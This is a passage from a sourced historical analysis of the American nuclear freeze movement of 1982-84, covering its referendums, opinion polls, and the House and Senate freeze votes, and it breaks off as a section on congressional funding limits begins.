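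The UN session ended in July without agreement on a disarmament program. In November the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted for a freeze, and the full Assembly followed in December. UN members had never voted on a freeze before, according to The Press' *U.N. backs N-arms freeze* (1982). The Soviet Union and its allies supported both proposals before the committee, which is unlikely to have reassured Americans who already suspected that the idea served Moscow.

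### Was it the largest protest of its kind?

In 2007, Schell looked back on the rally as the movement's peak. In a passage quoted in *The June 12, 1982 March and Rally for Peace and Disarmament* (2010), he wrote that the tide of protest "thereafter receded steadily." When the UN held its next special session on disarmament in 1988, about 60,000 people came to Central Park, according to the police count reported in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

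The 1982 rally was probably the largest single gathering in the United States against a possible cause of human extinction. It looks less exceptional beside antinuclear protests in other countries. In October 1983, about 550,000 people, nearly 4 percent of the Dutch population, demonstrated in The Hague against new American missiles. A million people would have been less than half a percent of Americans. After fallout from the 1954 Bikini test hit a Japanese fishing boat, more than 30 million people in Japan, about a third of the country, signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. Japan, Australia and New Zealand also had the largest protest rallies in their histories in the early 1980s, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Freeze campaign*.

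Other causes have drawn more Americans. Organizers of the first Earth Day, in 1970, claimed 20 million participants, and the Women's March of 2017 brought out at least three million people in one day across hundreds of cities. Neither was a protest against extinction, though some Earth Day participants thought environmental collapse might lead to it.

The American campaign did have something that the Dutch and Japanese campaigns lacked: millions of people voted on its demand.

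### Town meetings, councils and legislatures

The first large group of votes came at New England town meetings, where residents gather to decide local business. In March 1982, 88 percent of the 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a bilateral freeze. By the end of that month, Time had counted 257 town meetings, 31 city councils and six state legislatures in favor, in an article reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's background packet *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement*. By November 1983, the totals were more than 370 city councils, 71 county councils, and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures.

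These totals are poor evidence of what most residents thought, because only a fraction of a town's voters attend its meeting and activists could choose where to introduce a resolution. They are better evidence of the campaign's reach. By mid-1982 the campaign was active in three quarters of congressional districts. Eight city councils in South Dakota, which had 150 missile sites, had passed freeze resolutions by March, and so had the supervisors of Loudoun County, Virginia.

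None of these bodies had any authority over nuclear weapons. A resolution drafted for the Alaska Legislature asks Congress to ask the president to propose a freeze to the Soviet Union, so all three would have had to act before a freeze could begin.

### The referendums

Wisconsin held the first statewide vote on September 14, 1982, and voters approved the measure by about three to one. It directed the state to tell the president and Congress that its people supported negotiating a moratorium and reductions, according to the text in Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*.

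Nine more states voted on a freeze on November 2, along with the District of Columbia and some cities and counties. Time's *Despite ballot-box appeal, the antinuke movement is worried* estimated that nearly a third of the electorate would have the chance to vote on one. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report put the share at one in four.

Counts of the results also differ. Lowenthal and Freedman give 25 wins out of 28. Jagoda (1982), in *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*, draws on a campaign press release and lists wins in eight states, the District of Columbia, and 29 cities and counties. Both counts leave three defeats, so they seem to differ only in how many small places they include. The measure lost in Arizona, Stone County in Arkansas, and Mesa County in Colorado. It passed in Kearney, Nebraska, with 50.4 percent.

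The percentages below come from Ballotpedia's *1982 ballot measures* and its pages on New Jersey and Rhode Island, except Arizona's, which comes from Jagoda.

| State | Yes vote | What approval required |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 66.0% | The state sends the result to the president and leaders of Congress |
| Oregon | 61.6% | The state sends the president a message |
| Rhode Island | 58.7% | Nothing; the vote was a recommendation |
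| Michigan | 56.6% | The state sends a message to the president and other officials |
| California | 52.3% | The governor writes to the president and other officials |
| Arizona | 41% (defeated) | The governor writes a letter, and the last Sunday in May becomes "Peace Sunday" |

Massachusetts, Montana and North Dakota also approved measures. Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)* puts Arizona's figure at 45 percent, but this looks like the result of a copying error. Its total for the no side, 331,985, is the same as the one it lists for the next question on the ballot, about voter registration. Jagoda's 41 percent, with 96 percent of the vote counted, fits the turnout on Arizona's other questions better.

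As the table shows, the votes were advisory, and none of these six could require anything more than a letter. New Jersey told voters that its referendum was "non-binding" in an official explanation reprinted in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. A state could have done little more, since the federal government controls nuclear weapons and treaties. But voters could say yes without giving up anything, such as a contract at a local weapons plant.

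The ballot questions also varied more than the campaign acknowledged. California's question specified an immediate halt to testing, production and deployment. The New Jersey and Michigan questions added that the savings should go to civilian purposes. The Massachusetts question, as preserved by the City of Somerville, asked whether the government should "work vigorously to negotiate" a moratorium and reduction, with appropriate verification. A voter who thought Reagan was already negotiating vigorously in the START talks could have voted yes.

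Jagoda gives the average result as 60 percent to 40. The combined vote in the five approving states in the table was closer, with 56 percent of about 13.4 million voters in favor. Californians cast more than half of those votes, and their state had the closest result of the five.

California is also the best test of how well support held up under attack. Activists there gathered more than 600,000 signatures, nearly twice as many as they needed, and early estimates in March suggested the measure could win with 65 percent. It lost most of that lead over the following months, while Reagan and his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, argued against a freeze. Oregon's measure also did somewhat worse than polls had predicted. The Heritage Foundation, writing the day after the vote, thought the freeze had done well in the states partly because few local groups had organized against it.

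Denver approved a freeze on November 2. The same day, Colorado voters rejected, by 63 percent to 37, a constitutional amendment that would have let taxpayers direct part of their tax return to a conversion fund for Rocky Flats, the plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for warheads. Voters may have opposed the amendment for reasons unrelated to arms control, but the result suggests that some supporters of a freeze would not vote to convert a nearby weapons plant.

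Forsberg and Kehler's campaign called the November result "a clear and unprecedented mandate". The Heritage Foundation countered that a yes-or-no ballot could not capture people's reservations, and that many had used it to express "general hopes" for less nuclear danger. This criticism is fair, but it applies to most referendums, and California's voters were considering a specific policy. Pollsters had been asking people about their reservations since the spring.

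### Support in the polls, and its conditions

A CBS News/New York Times poll found that 72 percent of Americans favored freezing both countries' arsenals at their present levels, but only 30 percent would support a freeze that gave the Soviet Union an advantage. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reported both numbers two days after the rally. Interviewers for the CBS News/New York Times surveys that year telephoned households and questioned one person in each, so the respondents, unlike the marchers, had not volunteered to take part.

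Gallup's results were similar. Andrew Kohut, its president, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report a week before the November election that close to 70 percent supported a "bilateral, verifiable freeze", and that the figure had barely moved in 15 months. But 61 percent opposed a freeze if the Soviet Union would keep a nuclear advantage, and 60 percent did not trust the Soviets to keep the agreement. Kohut said that wording changed the answers a great deal, especially when a question described a freeze by the United States alone.

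Gallup's question assumed that each side could check on the other, so the famous 70 percent supported a freeze whose hardest problem, verification, was already solved. Experts doubted that a halt to factory production could be verified. Respondents who distrusted Moscow could say yes because the question included that safeguard. Few poll questions can avoid such assumptions, but a president who insisted that nobody could verify a freeze was attacking the condition on which most of its support depended.

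The same goes for the balance of forces. Reagan said that the Soviet Union was ahead. Anyone who believed him would have understood a freeze at present levels as one that preserved a Soviet advantage, which only 30 percent accepted. Supporters could answer that the two sides were roughly equal, so the poll question that assumed a Soviet advantage described a situation that did not exist. But then their majority depended on winning a technical argument about the arsenals, which Forsberg had hoped to avoid.

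Conditional support for a freeze came from both left and right. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) reported on a survey of evangelical Christians that Gallup conducted that year for the National Association of Evangelicals. Most approved of Reagan's nuclear arms policies and would also support a freeze under the right conditions. On several key questions, between a quarter and a third had no opinion, about 10 points more than in the general public.

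The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey*, taken in November and December, found marked differences between public opinion and administration policy on arms control and defense spending. In Time's December poll, 51 percent opposed producing the MX missile and 35 percent supported it, even though Reagan had just argued for it on television. But the share who thought the country had enough nuclear weapons fell from 71 percent to 59 percent in two months. People seem to have been more willing to give up one missile with obvious problems than to accept that the whole buildup was unnecessary.

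These numbers are hard to reconcile with one theory of how public opinion affects arms control. In *The Politics of Failure*, an MIT dissertation, Graham (1989) compared more than 500 surveys with government decisions on four arms control efforts between 1945 and 1980. He concluded that support of 60 to 69 percent influences policy even against powerful bureaucratic opposition, and that at 70 to 79 percent the political system does what the public wants. Support for the freeze was at the boundary between these ranges, but the government did not adopt it.

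Graham could reply that the real level of support was the 30 percent left after the hostile question, and in his scheme support below 50 percent rarely matters. That would defend the theory but make it hard to use, because an analyst would have to know which wording of the question counted before the government acted. He also found that people knew and cared about nuclear weapons twice as much as about negotiations or agreements to limit them. That finding fits the freeze better, because a person can be very frightened of nuclear war without following what Congress is doing about it.

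### How many people would vote on it

In April 1982 the Federation of American Scientists predicted that the freeze could become a "nuclear right to life movement", able to punish legislators in elections as opponents of abortion did. To do that, it needed voters who would abandon a candidate over this one issue, not just voters who agreed with it.

John Isaacs was a director of Peace PAC, a political action committee that had drawn up a "Doomsday Dozen" of House members who had voted against the freeze in August. He told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that perhaps 2 to 5 percent of people would vote on the basis of the freeze, and that he hoped to defeat three to six of the twelve. In a recent Newsweek poll, 61 percent had said they were more likely to vote against a candidate who opposed a verifiable freeze. The two figures differ so widely because poll respondents considered the freeze in isolation,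 while voters had to weigh it against every other issue. Unemployment was above 10 percent that fall, and Kohut said that the economy far overshadowed the freeze nationally, though the freeze might matter in particular districts where candidates fought over it.

Isaacs had little money to work with. Peace PAC gave its candidates between $500 and $4,000 each. One of them, Marty Martinez of California, got $1,000 for a race in which his opponent, John Rousselot, expected to spend more than $500,000. A separate television commercial attacked ten Republicans by name, but a week before the election, no station in six of the target areas had agreed to sell time for it.

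Rousselot, one of the Doomsday Dozen, said on the program that the freeze was not hurting him and that he supported one if it rested on true equality and proper monitoring. He lost the following week, but little of that should be credited to the freeze, because redistricting had put him up against another incumbent in a district where half the territory was new to him.

Other races suggest that opposing the freeze carried little political risk. Californians approved the freeze but on the same ballot elected Pete Wilson, who opposed it, to the Senate. He beat Governor Jerry Brown, whose campaign had run a commercial implying that a vote for Brown was a vote to stay alive. The safest answer for a candidate who opposed the freeze was to support something that sounded better. When Senator Henry Jackson's Republican challenger in Washington State attacked him for resisting the freeze, Jackson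 replied with an advertisement calling for nuclear weapons to go "down to zero, if possible", and won easily.

Two to five percent can still decide a close election. Robert Michel, the Republican leader in the House and a target of the television commercial, kept his seat in Peoria with less than 52 percent of the vote. A few defeats in races that close might have frightened other members, as Isaacs hoped, but in a recession nobody could have confidently attributed them to the freeze.

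The 1984 presidential election gave voters a clearer choice, because Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, supported a freeze and Reagan still opposed it. Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble (1984) reported in *Public mood* that Americans now thought their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear war, and seemed ready for more far-reaching arms control. But the economy had recovered, and Reagan had begun to speak more gently about the Soviet Union. He won about 59 percent of the popular vote and 49 states, including all nine that had approved a freeze in 1982. If 70 percent of voters still favored a freeze, then at least 29 percent of voters favored it and voted for Reagan, which would be nearly half of his supporters.

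## The freeze resolution in Congress, vote by vote

The House voted on the freeze in 1982 and 1983, and the Senate in 1983 and 1984. Supporters won only the 1983 House vote, and by then the two sides disagreed about what the House had passed.

### Rival texts in 1982

Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the House companion to Kennedy and Hatfield's resolution. William Carney of New York introduced the companion to Jackson and Warner's, which put reductions before the freeze. Carney's was a concurrent resolution, so it would never have gone to the president. Reagan had endorsed the Jackson-Warner plan, so he too formally favored an eventual freeze on nuclear weapons. Lowenthal and Freedman remarked that members now seemed to disagree less about the idea of a freeze than about whether it should come before or after reductions.

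The administration still did not want Congress to endorse an immediate freeze, even in a nonbinding resolution. Its officials argued that such a resolution would show Moscow what Congress was likely to accept, and might encourage Soviet leaders to bypass the negotiators and appeal directly to Congress and the American public. Nobody could put similar pressure on the Soviet government. The worry was reasonable, and it applied whether or not a resolution was binding, which helps explain why the White House fought so hard over resolutions it could have ignored.

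Soviet leaders tried to use the movement. In May 1982 Leonid Brezhnev proposed freezing the number of strategic weapons on both sides as soon as the START talks opened, and the Soviet press described the Soviet Union as in the vanguard of the peace movement. Brezhnev's freeze was looser than Forsberg's because it would have limited the modernization of weapons without stopping it.

In the Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee held hearings in April and May and then wrote its own resolution, S.J.Res. 212. It praised Reagan's START proposal, called for sharp cuts to equal levels, and asked the United States not to undercut the SALT agreements. The committee left out the word "freeze" and approved the text by 12 to 5 in June. In September, a Judiciary subcommittee found the resolution unconstitutional and advised the full Senate to reject it. Senators who thought Congress had no right to offer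 the president praise and general advice were unlikely to let it tell him to negotiate a freeze. The Senate did not vote on a freeze resolution that year.

### The House vote of August 5, 1982

The House Foreign Affairs Committee was bolder, approving H.J.Res. 521 on June 23. The resolution urged that START produce a "mutual, verifiable freeze" on testing, production and further deployment, followed by reductions. One newspaper reported the committee vote as 26 to 9, but Lowenthal and Freedman, writing for Congress, state three times that it was 28 to 8.

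The resolution also declared that the United States "shall promptly approve" SALT II, provided that adequate means of verification remained. The wording was mandatory, but only the Senate could approve a treaty.

Opponents needed a way to vote against the committee's freeze resolution without seeming to favor an arms race, so they offered a freeze of their own. The Heritage Foundation's *A Freeze Makes No Sense* (1982), a brief against the resolution published eight days before the debate, conceded that the slogan's appeal was "almost irresistible".

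William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, moved to replace the committee's entire text with a substitute that supported START and urged the Soviet Union to accept an agreement freezing strategic forces at "equal and substantially reduced levels". Instead of approving SALT II, the substitute reaffirmed an existing law against agreements that left the United States with inferior forces. Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982), an entry in a database of congressional roll calls, shows that the House had already added language from Representative Benjamin Gilman expressing the sense of Congress that the risks of a continued arms race were unacceptable and that START deserved the highest priority. Members who voted for Broomfield's version could therefore support a freeze and oppose the arms race while siding with the president.

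The House adopted the substitute by 204 to 202. If one supporter had switched sides, the resulting tie would have defeated the substitute and left the committee's freeze in place. A motion to send the measure back to committee then failed, 175 to 229, and the House passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125.

In the last of these votes, at least 69 of the 273 members who voted yes had not voted for the substitute earlier that day. A few may have missed the earlier vote, but most were presumably supporters of an immediate freeze who, having lost, did not want to go on record against an arms control resolution, even though they thought Broomfield's text was the wrong policy.

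Reagan congratulated the House that evening. In a statement preserved by the Reagan Library (1982), he said the vote gave strong support to his negotiators in Geneva, and he thanked Broomfield, Carney and Samuel Stratton, a New York Democrat, for writing the resolution and getting it passed. Two days later, the Soviet news agency TASS accused the administration of winning by scare tactics and blackmail.

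The campaign's supporters had started with a resolution meant to rebuke Reagan's arms policy, and the House had turned it into an endorsement. The narrow margin mattered more politically than legally, because even if the committee's text had won by two votes, it would still have needed a majority in the Republican Senate and the signature of Reagan, who opposed it.

### Forty-two hours of debate

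Democrats gained 26 House seats that November, and the freeze returned in the new Congress as H.J.Res. 13, sponsored by Clement Zablocki of Wisconsin, the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee approved it 27 to 9, with four Republicans and all but one Democrat in favor, according to Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended*. The resolution's title no longer mentioned approving SALT II, which gave opponents one less thing to attack.

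Time magazine expected the full House to pass the resolution within the week, but it took nearly two months. Members debated it on six days, for 42 hours in all.

Rahall, a Democratic supporter of the resolution, reprinted his March speech in *Weekly Report*, a newsletter to his West Virginia constituents. In it, he asked the House for a freeze with "no ifs, ands, ors, or buts about it" and no weakening amendments. He also twice described the resolution as a set of guidelines and said Congress should "send the message". His opponents saw a tension between an unqualified halt and a guideline, though Rahall apparently did not.

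Mackay writes in *The nuclear freeze resolution* that much of the debate got stuck on whether the measure would bind the president and his negotiators. H.J.Res. 13 was ambiguous on this point. As a joint resolution, it could become law, but its sponsors had written it as a list of objectives that negotiators "should" pursue. A member could call it binding because of its form or nonbinding because of its wording. Supporters had reasons to do both, since they wanted to tell voters the House was stopping the arms race and assure colleagues it was not taking over the president's job.

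Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican who led the opposition, mocked the uncertainty over whether the resolution was binding. He pictured Zablocki standing on two stools that were sliding apart, one marked binding and the other not binding. When a colleague wondered whether the resolution might be semi-binding, Hyde compared the idea to "a carnivorous vegetarian or a reflective Democrat". Robert Michel, the Republican leader, said that embracing the resolution was like trying to embrace 50 pounds of jello.

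(Mackay's article, written for the magazine Illinois Issues, calls Zablocki a Republican. He was a Democrat, and his own party supplied every vote for his motion to limit the debate.)

On the first long day of debate, opponents proposed letting Reagan choose between negotiating a freeze and negotiating his own reductions. The proposal failed narrowly, 209 to 215. Stratton then tried to exempt Reagan's buildup, including the MX and the B-1 bomber, arguing that the freeze would otherwise cripple the American deterrent within a few years. NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reported that the House rejected his amendment, 195 to 226. Markey told Reagan's supporters that they could want these first-strike weapons, but that his side did not want to build them.

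Opponents kept offering amendments. On April 21 Zablocki won a vote of 214 to 194 to limit debate, which disposed of about 40 pending amendments to a central part of the resolution. No Republican voted for the limit, and 34 Democrats joined 160 Republicans in voting against it. Speaker Thomas O'Neill still insisted that the freeze was a matter of conscience and not a Democratic issue. According to the Oregon Daily Emerald's *Nuclear freeze nears a final vote in House* (1983), he predicted that it would pass by 50 to 100 votes, then postponed the resolution for another week.

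Paul Simon, an Illinois Democrat who supported the resolution, had lost patience with the debate. He told the House that everyone knew how it would end and that the resolution was basically a message to the president, so they should send it and move on.

### The Levitas amendment

The opponents won their most important change just before the end. Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, proposed requiring the reductions after a freeze to come "within a reasonable, specified period of time", which American and Soviet negotiators would set. His amendment passed 221 to 203. Both sides took it to mean that the freeze would lapse if the two countries missed the deadline, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*.

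If the negotiators had agreed to a freeze in 1984, with three years to agree on cuts and make them, and the talks had then stalled, both countries could have gone back to testing, building and deploying in 1987. A government that had never wanted the freeze would only have had to wait for the deadline. It could also have asked for a very short one at the start, because the amendment did not define "reasonable".

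The deadline in Levitas's amendment had some merit. Forsberg had always described a freeze as a step toward reductions, and without a deadline it might have become permanent. A deadline also put pressure on Moscow, which would lose the freeze's limits on new American weapons if it refused to cut its own. But the amendment made the freeze depend on success in the harder task of negotiating reductions, whereas the campaign had put the freeze first and considered it worth having whatever happened next.

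With that settled, the opponents agreed to a final vote. The House passed H.J.Res. 13 by 278 to 149 on May 4, a day after the American Catholic bishops had voted 238 to 9 to call for a halt to the arms race. The margin of 129 votes was bigger than O'Neill had predicted.

Shortly before the vote, Michel told the House that "the pure 'freeze' has lost". Sponsors replied that they had kept the central principle. Mackay judged that the final text neither endorsed Reagan's policy nor totally repudiated it, which seems right.

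### What the resolution would have required

Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) summarizes the final text clause by clause. Lowenthal and Freedman had earlier listed the main points of the version Zablocki introduced. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | As introduced | As the House passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Testing, production and deployment of warheads, missiles and other delivery systems | The same, but submarines do not count as delivery systems |
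| Reductions | Substantial and equitable, by ceilings, annual percentages or other means | By ceilings or other means, within a period the negotiators set |
| Missiles in Europe | START takes over the INF talks | The same, but without an agreement the United States may carry out NATO's 1979 decision to deploy new missiles |
| American weapons before an agreement | Not listed | Modernization and deployment may continue |
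| American weapons under a freeze | Not listed | One-for-one replacement by the same type, and measures on strategic systems to protect American lives |
| Weapons research | Not listed | A program of research, development and safety improvements continues |

If the Senate had agreed and Reagan had signed the resolution in May 1983, the Air Force could still have continued work on the MX, because the text allowed modernization and deployment until the United States and the Soviet Union ratified an agreement. The clause about NATO would have let the Army continue preparing to send Pershing II missiles to West Germany. The next underground test in Nevada could also have gone ahead. On May 24, less than three weeks after passing the freeze resolution, the House voted to fund the MX, which was consistent with the resolution's text.

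The resolution would have given Edward Rowny, the chief START negotiator, new advice that START should pursue a freeze consistent with maintaining equal overall nuclear capabilities. But the president thought the Soviet Union was ahead, so Rowny could have answered that a freeze at present levels would not meet that condition. Even the most practical request, to combine the START and INF talks, was phrased as something the talks "should" do, and the administration disliked the idea because it would complicate both.

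The resolution did contain some firmer language. It directed the president to make sure that each side could verify any agreement, but this duty would begin only once there was an agreement. Its strictest rule protected the arsenal by prohibiting any action to disarm or to reduce American forces except by treaty or legislation. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act had included the same prohibition since 1961.

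The amended resolution would not have required any official to stop doing anything, or to begin anything he did not choose to begin. The same was true of the version Zablocki introduced. Press reports described the resolution as nonbinding in April, before the Levitas amendment, and its supporters had been calling it a message since March. The amendments made that message harder to understand, but they did not remove any legal duty.

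Supporters could fairly say that several of the added clauses conceded little. A mutual freeze cannot begin until both sides agree to it, so a clause letting American programs continue until then only made that condition explicit. It also countered the false charge that the House wanted the United States to stop alone. Forsberg's own version, too, had allowed replacements and some new submarines.

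Other clauses went further. One provided that a freeze should not stop the United States from taking measures on strategic systems to protect American lives, and advocates of any new weapon will say that it does so. Another protected new aircraft and other systems that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. It applied during the negotiations, but it also showed how much the House wanted to keep building. In March the House had refused to exempt Reagan's buildup from a future freeze, but by May it had written into the resolution that the buildup could continue in the meantime. These positions are logically compatible, but the president could easily have misread them.

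Reagan read the resolution much as Michel had. In a May 5 statement (Reagan Library, 1983), he said he was pleased with the changes and found the Levitas amendment "especially welcome". He called the rest "ambiguous" and so inconsistent that it was difficult to interpret. For example, the House wanted both a freeze and a stable balance of forces, but he thought an immediate freeze would make that balance impossible. He said he could not responsibly support the resolution and expected opposition to grow if the debate moved to the Senate.

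The criticism is a little unfair, since anyone who thought the two sides were already about equal could want both without contradiction. But the House had not said whether it thought they were. It had made equality a condition and left the administration to judge whether it was met.

### Halloween in the Senate

Republicans controlled the Senate, and Kennedy and Hatfield could not get their resolution to the floor for a full debate, although it had reached the Senate calendar by October. Kennedy said he would have preferred a separate debate but saw no way to get a vote that year except by attaching the freeze to another measure. He chose H.J.Res. 308, which would raise the federal borrowing limit and which the Senate was trying to finish before the existing limit expired at midnight on October 31.

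The tactic had a legislative advantage. The government needed to borrow, so if both houses had kept the freeze language in the measure, Reagan could have rejected it only by vetoing the higher debt limit as well. He would not have faced that problem with a separate freeze resolution. But Kennedy's amendment, printed in full in the Congressional Record's *Senate-Monday, October 31, 1983* (1983), kept the "should" of the 1982 resolution, so Reagan could have signed it without changing anything.

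The deadline also gave opponents a reason to object that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Robert Dole of Kansas, who was managing the debt measure, called the freeze a "primetime amendment" written for the nightly news. He complained that four days of unrelated proposals had already cost the government $250 million. Kennedy answered that the freeze was relevant to the debt because it would save $100 billion over five years.

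The senators agreed on another 45 minutes for supporters and an hour for opponents. Dan Quayle of Indiana, a future vice president, wanted to know when the vote would come so that he could take his children trick-or-treating. Jake Garn of Utah, who had planned to speak at length against the freeze, cut his remarks short because of the deadline. The Senate spent a little over two hours on the subject, compared with 42 hours in the House.

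Kennedy aimed his most original argument at senators who feared the Soviet Union. He compared what the Soviets could build under a freeze with what they could build under Reagan's START proposal. A freeze would permit no new solid-fuel land-based missiles and no accurate long-range cruise missiles, while START's ceilings would permit up to 1,200 of the former and 3,500 of the latter. By his figures, the freeze was the tougher policy. He was assuming a worst case, in which the Soviet Union filled every ceiling with its newest weapons, but many of his opponents were used to making worst-case assumptions about Soviet plans.

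Kennedy was less convincing on verification. He said experts had testified that a freeze was at least as verifiable as other agreements, and that in any case "anything which cannot be verified will not be frozen." (The fact sheet he had printed in the Record omits the "not" after "can", which reverses the meaning.) This rule answers the objection by narrowing the freeze. If factory production and component testing proved unverifiable, his freeze would leave out much of what Forsberg had wanted to stop.

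Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, argued against the freeze. He said the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to replace deterrence with something untried. By his account, the Soviet Union had spent $140 billion more than the United States on strategic forces since 1972 and had nearly finished modernizing them. Seventy percent of its warheads were on launchers less than five years old, while 77 percent of American warheads were at least 15 years old. He argued that a freeze would therefore stop eight American systems, most of them not yet deployed, and leave the Soviet Union with newer weapons. It would also forbid the tests needed to make warheads less likely to explode by accident.

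The point about age was serious, and Kennedy answered only part of it with his chart. He had shown that a freeze would stop the next generation of Soviet weapons, but Helms was worried about the generation just deployed. Kennedy replied that either side could always find some imperfection to justify one more round, and that the United States had more warheads anyway, 9,900 to 7,800.

Helms's history was weaker. He claimed that the two countries had already tried seven freezes and that the Soviet Union had violated or ignored every one. But his list includes Jimmy Carter's decisions to cancel the B-1 bomber and the neutron bomb, and two other American decisions taken in the hope that Moscow would follow. The Soviet Union could not have violated these because it had not promised to match them. Another item is a pledge by Brezhnev alone, which Helms said the Soviet Union had broken. Only the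 nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 and the SALT I agreements limited both countries, and SALT I allowed new missiles. The moratorium is his best example, since the Soviet Union ended it abruptly in 1961 with a large series of tests. But it was uninspected, while Kennedy and Hatfield were asking for a verifiable freeze.

Hatfield acknowledged that a debt measure was perhaps not the best place for the freeze. He spoke mostly about money and about accidents, citing almost 4,000 false alarms in the American warning system over 18 months.

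Dole moved to table the amendment, or set it aside without a direct vote. His motion passed by 58 to 40, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* (1983). Some of the 58 may have wanted only to finish the debt measure, so the number probably overstates the opposition to a freeze. Still, no senator had to vote to table the amendment, and those who did passed up a chance to go on record for a freeze.

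### How close the freeze came

The votes are easier to compare when the freeze's supporters are all in the same column, whether they were voting yes or no.

| Date | Question | For the freeze side | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 1982 | Broomfield's substitute | 202 | 204 |
| March 1983 | Letting Reagan choose reductions instead | 215 | 209 |
| March 1983 | Exempting Reagan's buildup | 226 | 195 |
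| May 1983 | The Levitas deadline for reductions | 203 | 221 |
| May 4, 1983 | Final passage in the House | 278 | 149 |
| October 31, 1983 | Tabling the freeze in the Senate | 40 | 58 |

Comparing the lopsided vote on final passage with the defeat of the previous August exaggerates the change in opinion, because the House was voting on different questions. In August 1982, members chose between an immediate freeze and Reagan's order of events. The nearest equivalent in 1983 was the vote on an amendment that would have let Reagan pursue his own reductions in place of a freeze. The freeze side lost the 1982 vote by two votes and won the 1983 vote by six.

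That is a small gain for seven months in which the freeze won more than two dozen local and state referendums and the party that mostly supported it picked up 26 seats in a national election. The figure probably understates the change somewhat, because an amendment that gave the president a choice was milder than one that struck out the freeze altogether and so should have been harder to defeat. The freeze side won by 31 on Stratton's amendment.

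Some of that support was gone by May. The freeze side had 215 votes on letting Reagan choose and 203 on Levitas's amendment, a net loss of 12, with 424 members voting each time. After Levitas's amendment passed, support rose by 75, to 278, on final passage. Most likely, his amendment and the others had made the resolution acceptable to doubtful members. If so, many of the 278 were voting for the changes as much as for the freeze.

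Reporters expected Reagan to veto the resolution if it ever reached him. With the 427 members who voted on May 4, a two-thirds majority to override would have taken 285 votes. The resolution got 278, or 65.1 percent, which was seven short. That margin alone is not enough to conclude that a slightly better campaign would have beaten the president.

But the 278 votes were for a resolution that let every American weapons program continue. A freeze strict enough for Reagan to seriously resist would have received fewer votes. The Stratton amendment was the closest the House came to voting on whether a freeze should actually stop the MX. The freeze side got 226 of 421 votes on it, 55 short of two thirds. It fell 68 short of two thirds in the vote on letting Reagan choose.

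The Senate was much further away. In March 1983, Reuters counted 34 senators in favor of the resolution, the same number that had sponsored it a year earlier. In October, the Senate voted 58 to 40 for Dole's motion to table the freeze amendment. If nine senators had switched sides, the motion would have failed on a tie, but the Senate would still have had to pass the amendment. Overriding a veto with 98 senators voting would have required 66 votes, 26 more than the freeze had.

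Kennedy tried again on October 5, 1984, a month before the presidential election, with an amendment to another debt-limit measure. The Senate tabled it by 55 to 42, as Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654* (1984) records. The freeze had gained two votes after another year of campaigning but was still seven short of a majority of those voting.

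## The binding limits Congress did enact, 1983 to 1992

On May 24, 1983, twenty days after passing the freeze resolution, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*. At least 82 of the freeze's 278 supporters, nearly three in ten, must have voted for the MX, because the 149 members who opposed the freeze and the eight who had not voted on it could have supplied at most 157 of the 239 votes. The true number was probably higher.

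Reagan thanked both parties for a "wise, courageous step forward for America" (Reagan Library, 1983). The Senate then agreed by 59 to 39, releasing $625 million toward his plan for 100 missiles with ten warheads each (NZPA, *Senate passes MX cash vote*).

Over the next nine years, Congress enacted three binding limits, all in funding bills. It capped the number of MX missiles in silos, banned tests of an anti-satellite weapon (ASAT) against objects in space, and suspended nuclear testing. None of these was a freeze, and the movement deserves more credit for some than for others.

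### How a funding restriction works

The House released the MX money through a concurrent resolution, which normally has no legal force. This one did because of a spending law from the previous December. According to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 778*, the law barred the Pentagon from beginning full-scale development of a way to base the MX until both houses approved one. Either house could therefore have stopped the program by not acting.

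Most funding restrictions are simpler. They work like this:

1. The Constitution forbids the Treasury to pay out money unless a law appropriates it, so the Pentagon needs new appropriations for each fiscal year, which begins on October 1.
2. A member who wants to stop an activity proposes a clause for the spending bill, usually starting "None of the funds". The clause does not need a bill of its own.
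3. The House and Senate negotiate a single text. Many clauses disappear at this stage because one side trades them for something else.
4. The president signs or vetoes the whole bill. He cannot strike out one clause.
5. If he signs, officials may not spend money on the forbidden activity, whatever he thinks of the policy. Those who do so knowingly risk dismissal or prosecution.

The fourth step makes a veto hard. In December 1985 Congress sent Reagan a bill that funded much of the government and also contained the ASAT test ban. According to the Los Angeles Times' *President Signs $368-Billion Funding Bill*, the bill gave him $2.75 billion for research on "Star Wars", his proposed missile defense, almost twice the previous year's amount. Reagan signed it. Vetoing it to save the ASAT tests would have meant rejecting that money too, nearly three months into the fiscal year.

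Reagan did the same with a defense authorization law in November 1986. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1986), he objected to clauses that gave congressional committees control over some spending, but he judged the law as a whole a step toward a stronger defense.

Presidents have leverage too. Members want their own projects funded and do not want to be blamed for closing government offices, so a credible veto threat can persuade them to drop a clause. Most funding restrictions last only as long as the money they govern, so supporters usually have to win the vote again every year.

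### The cap on MX missiles

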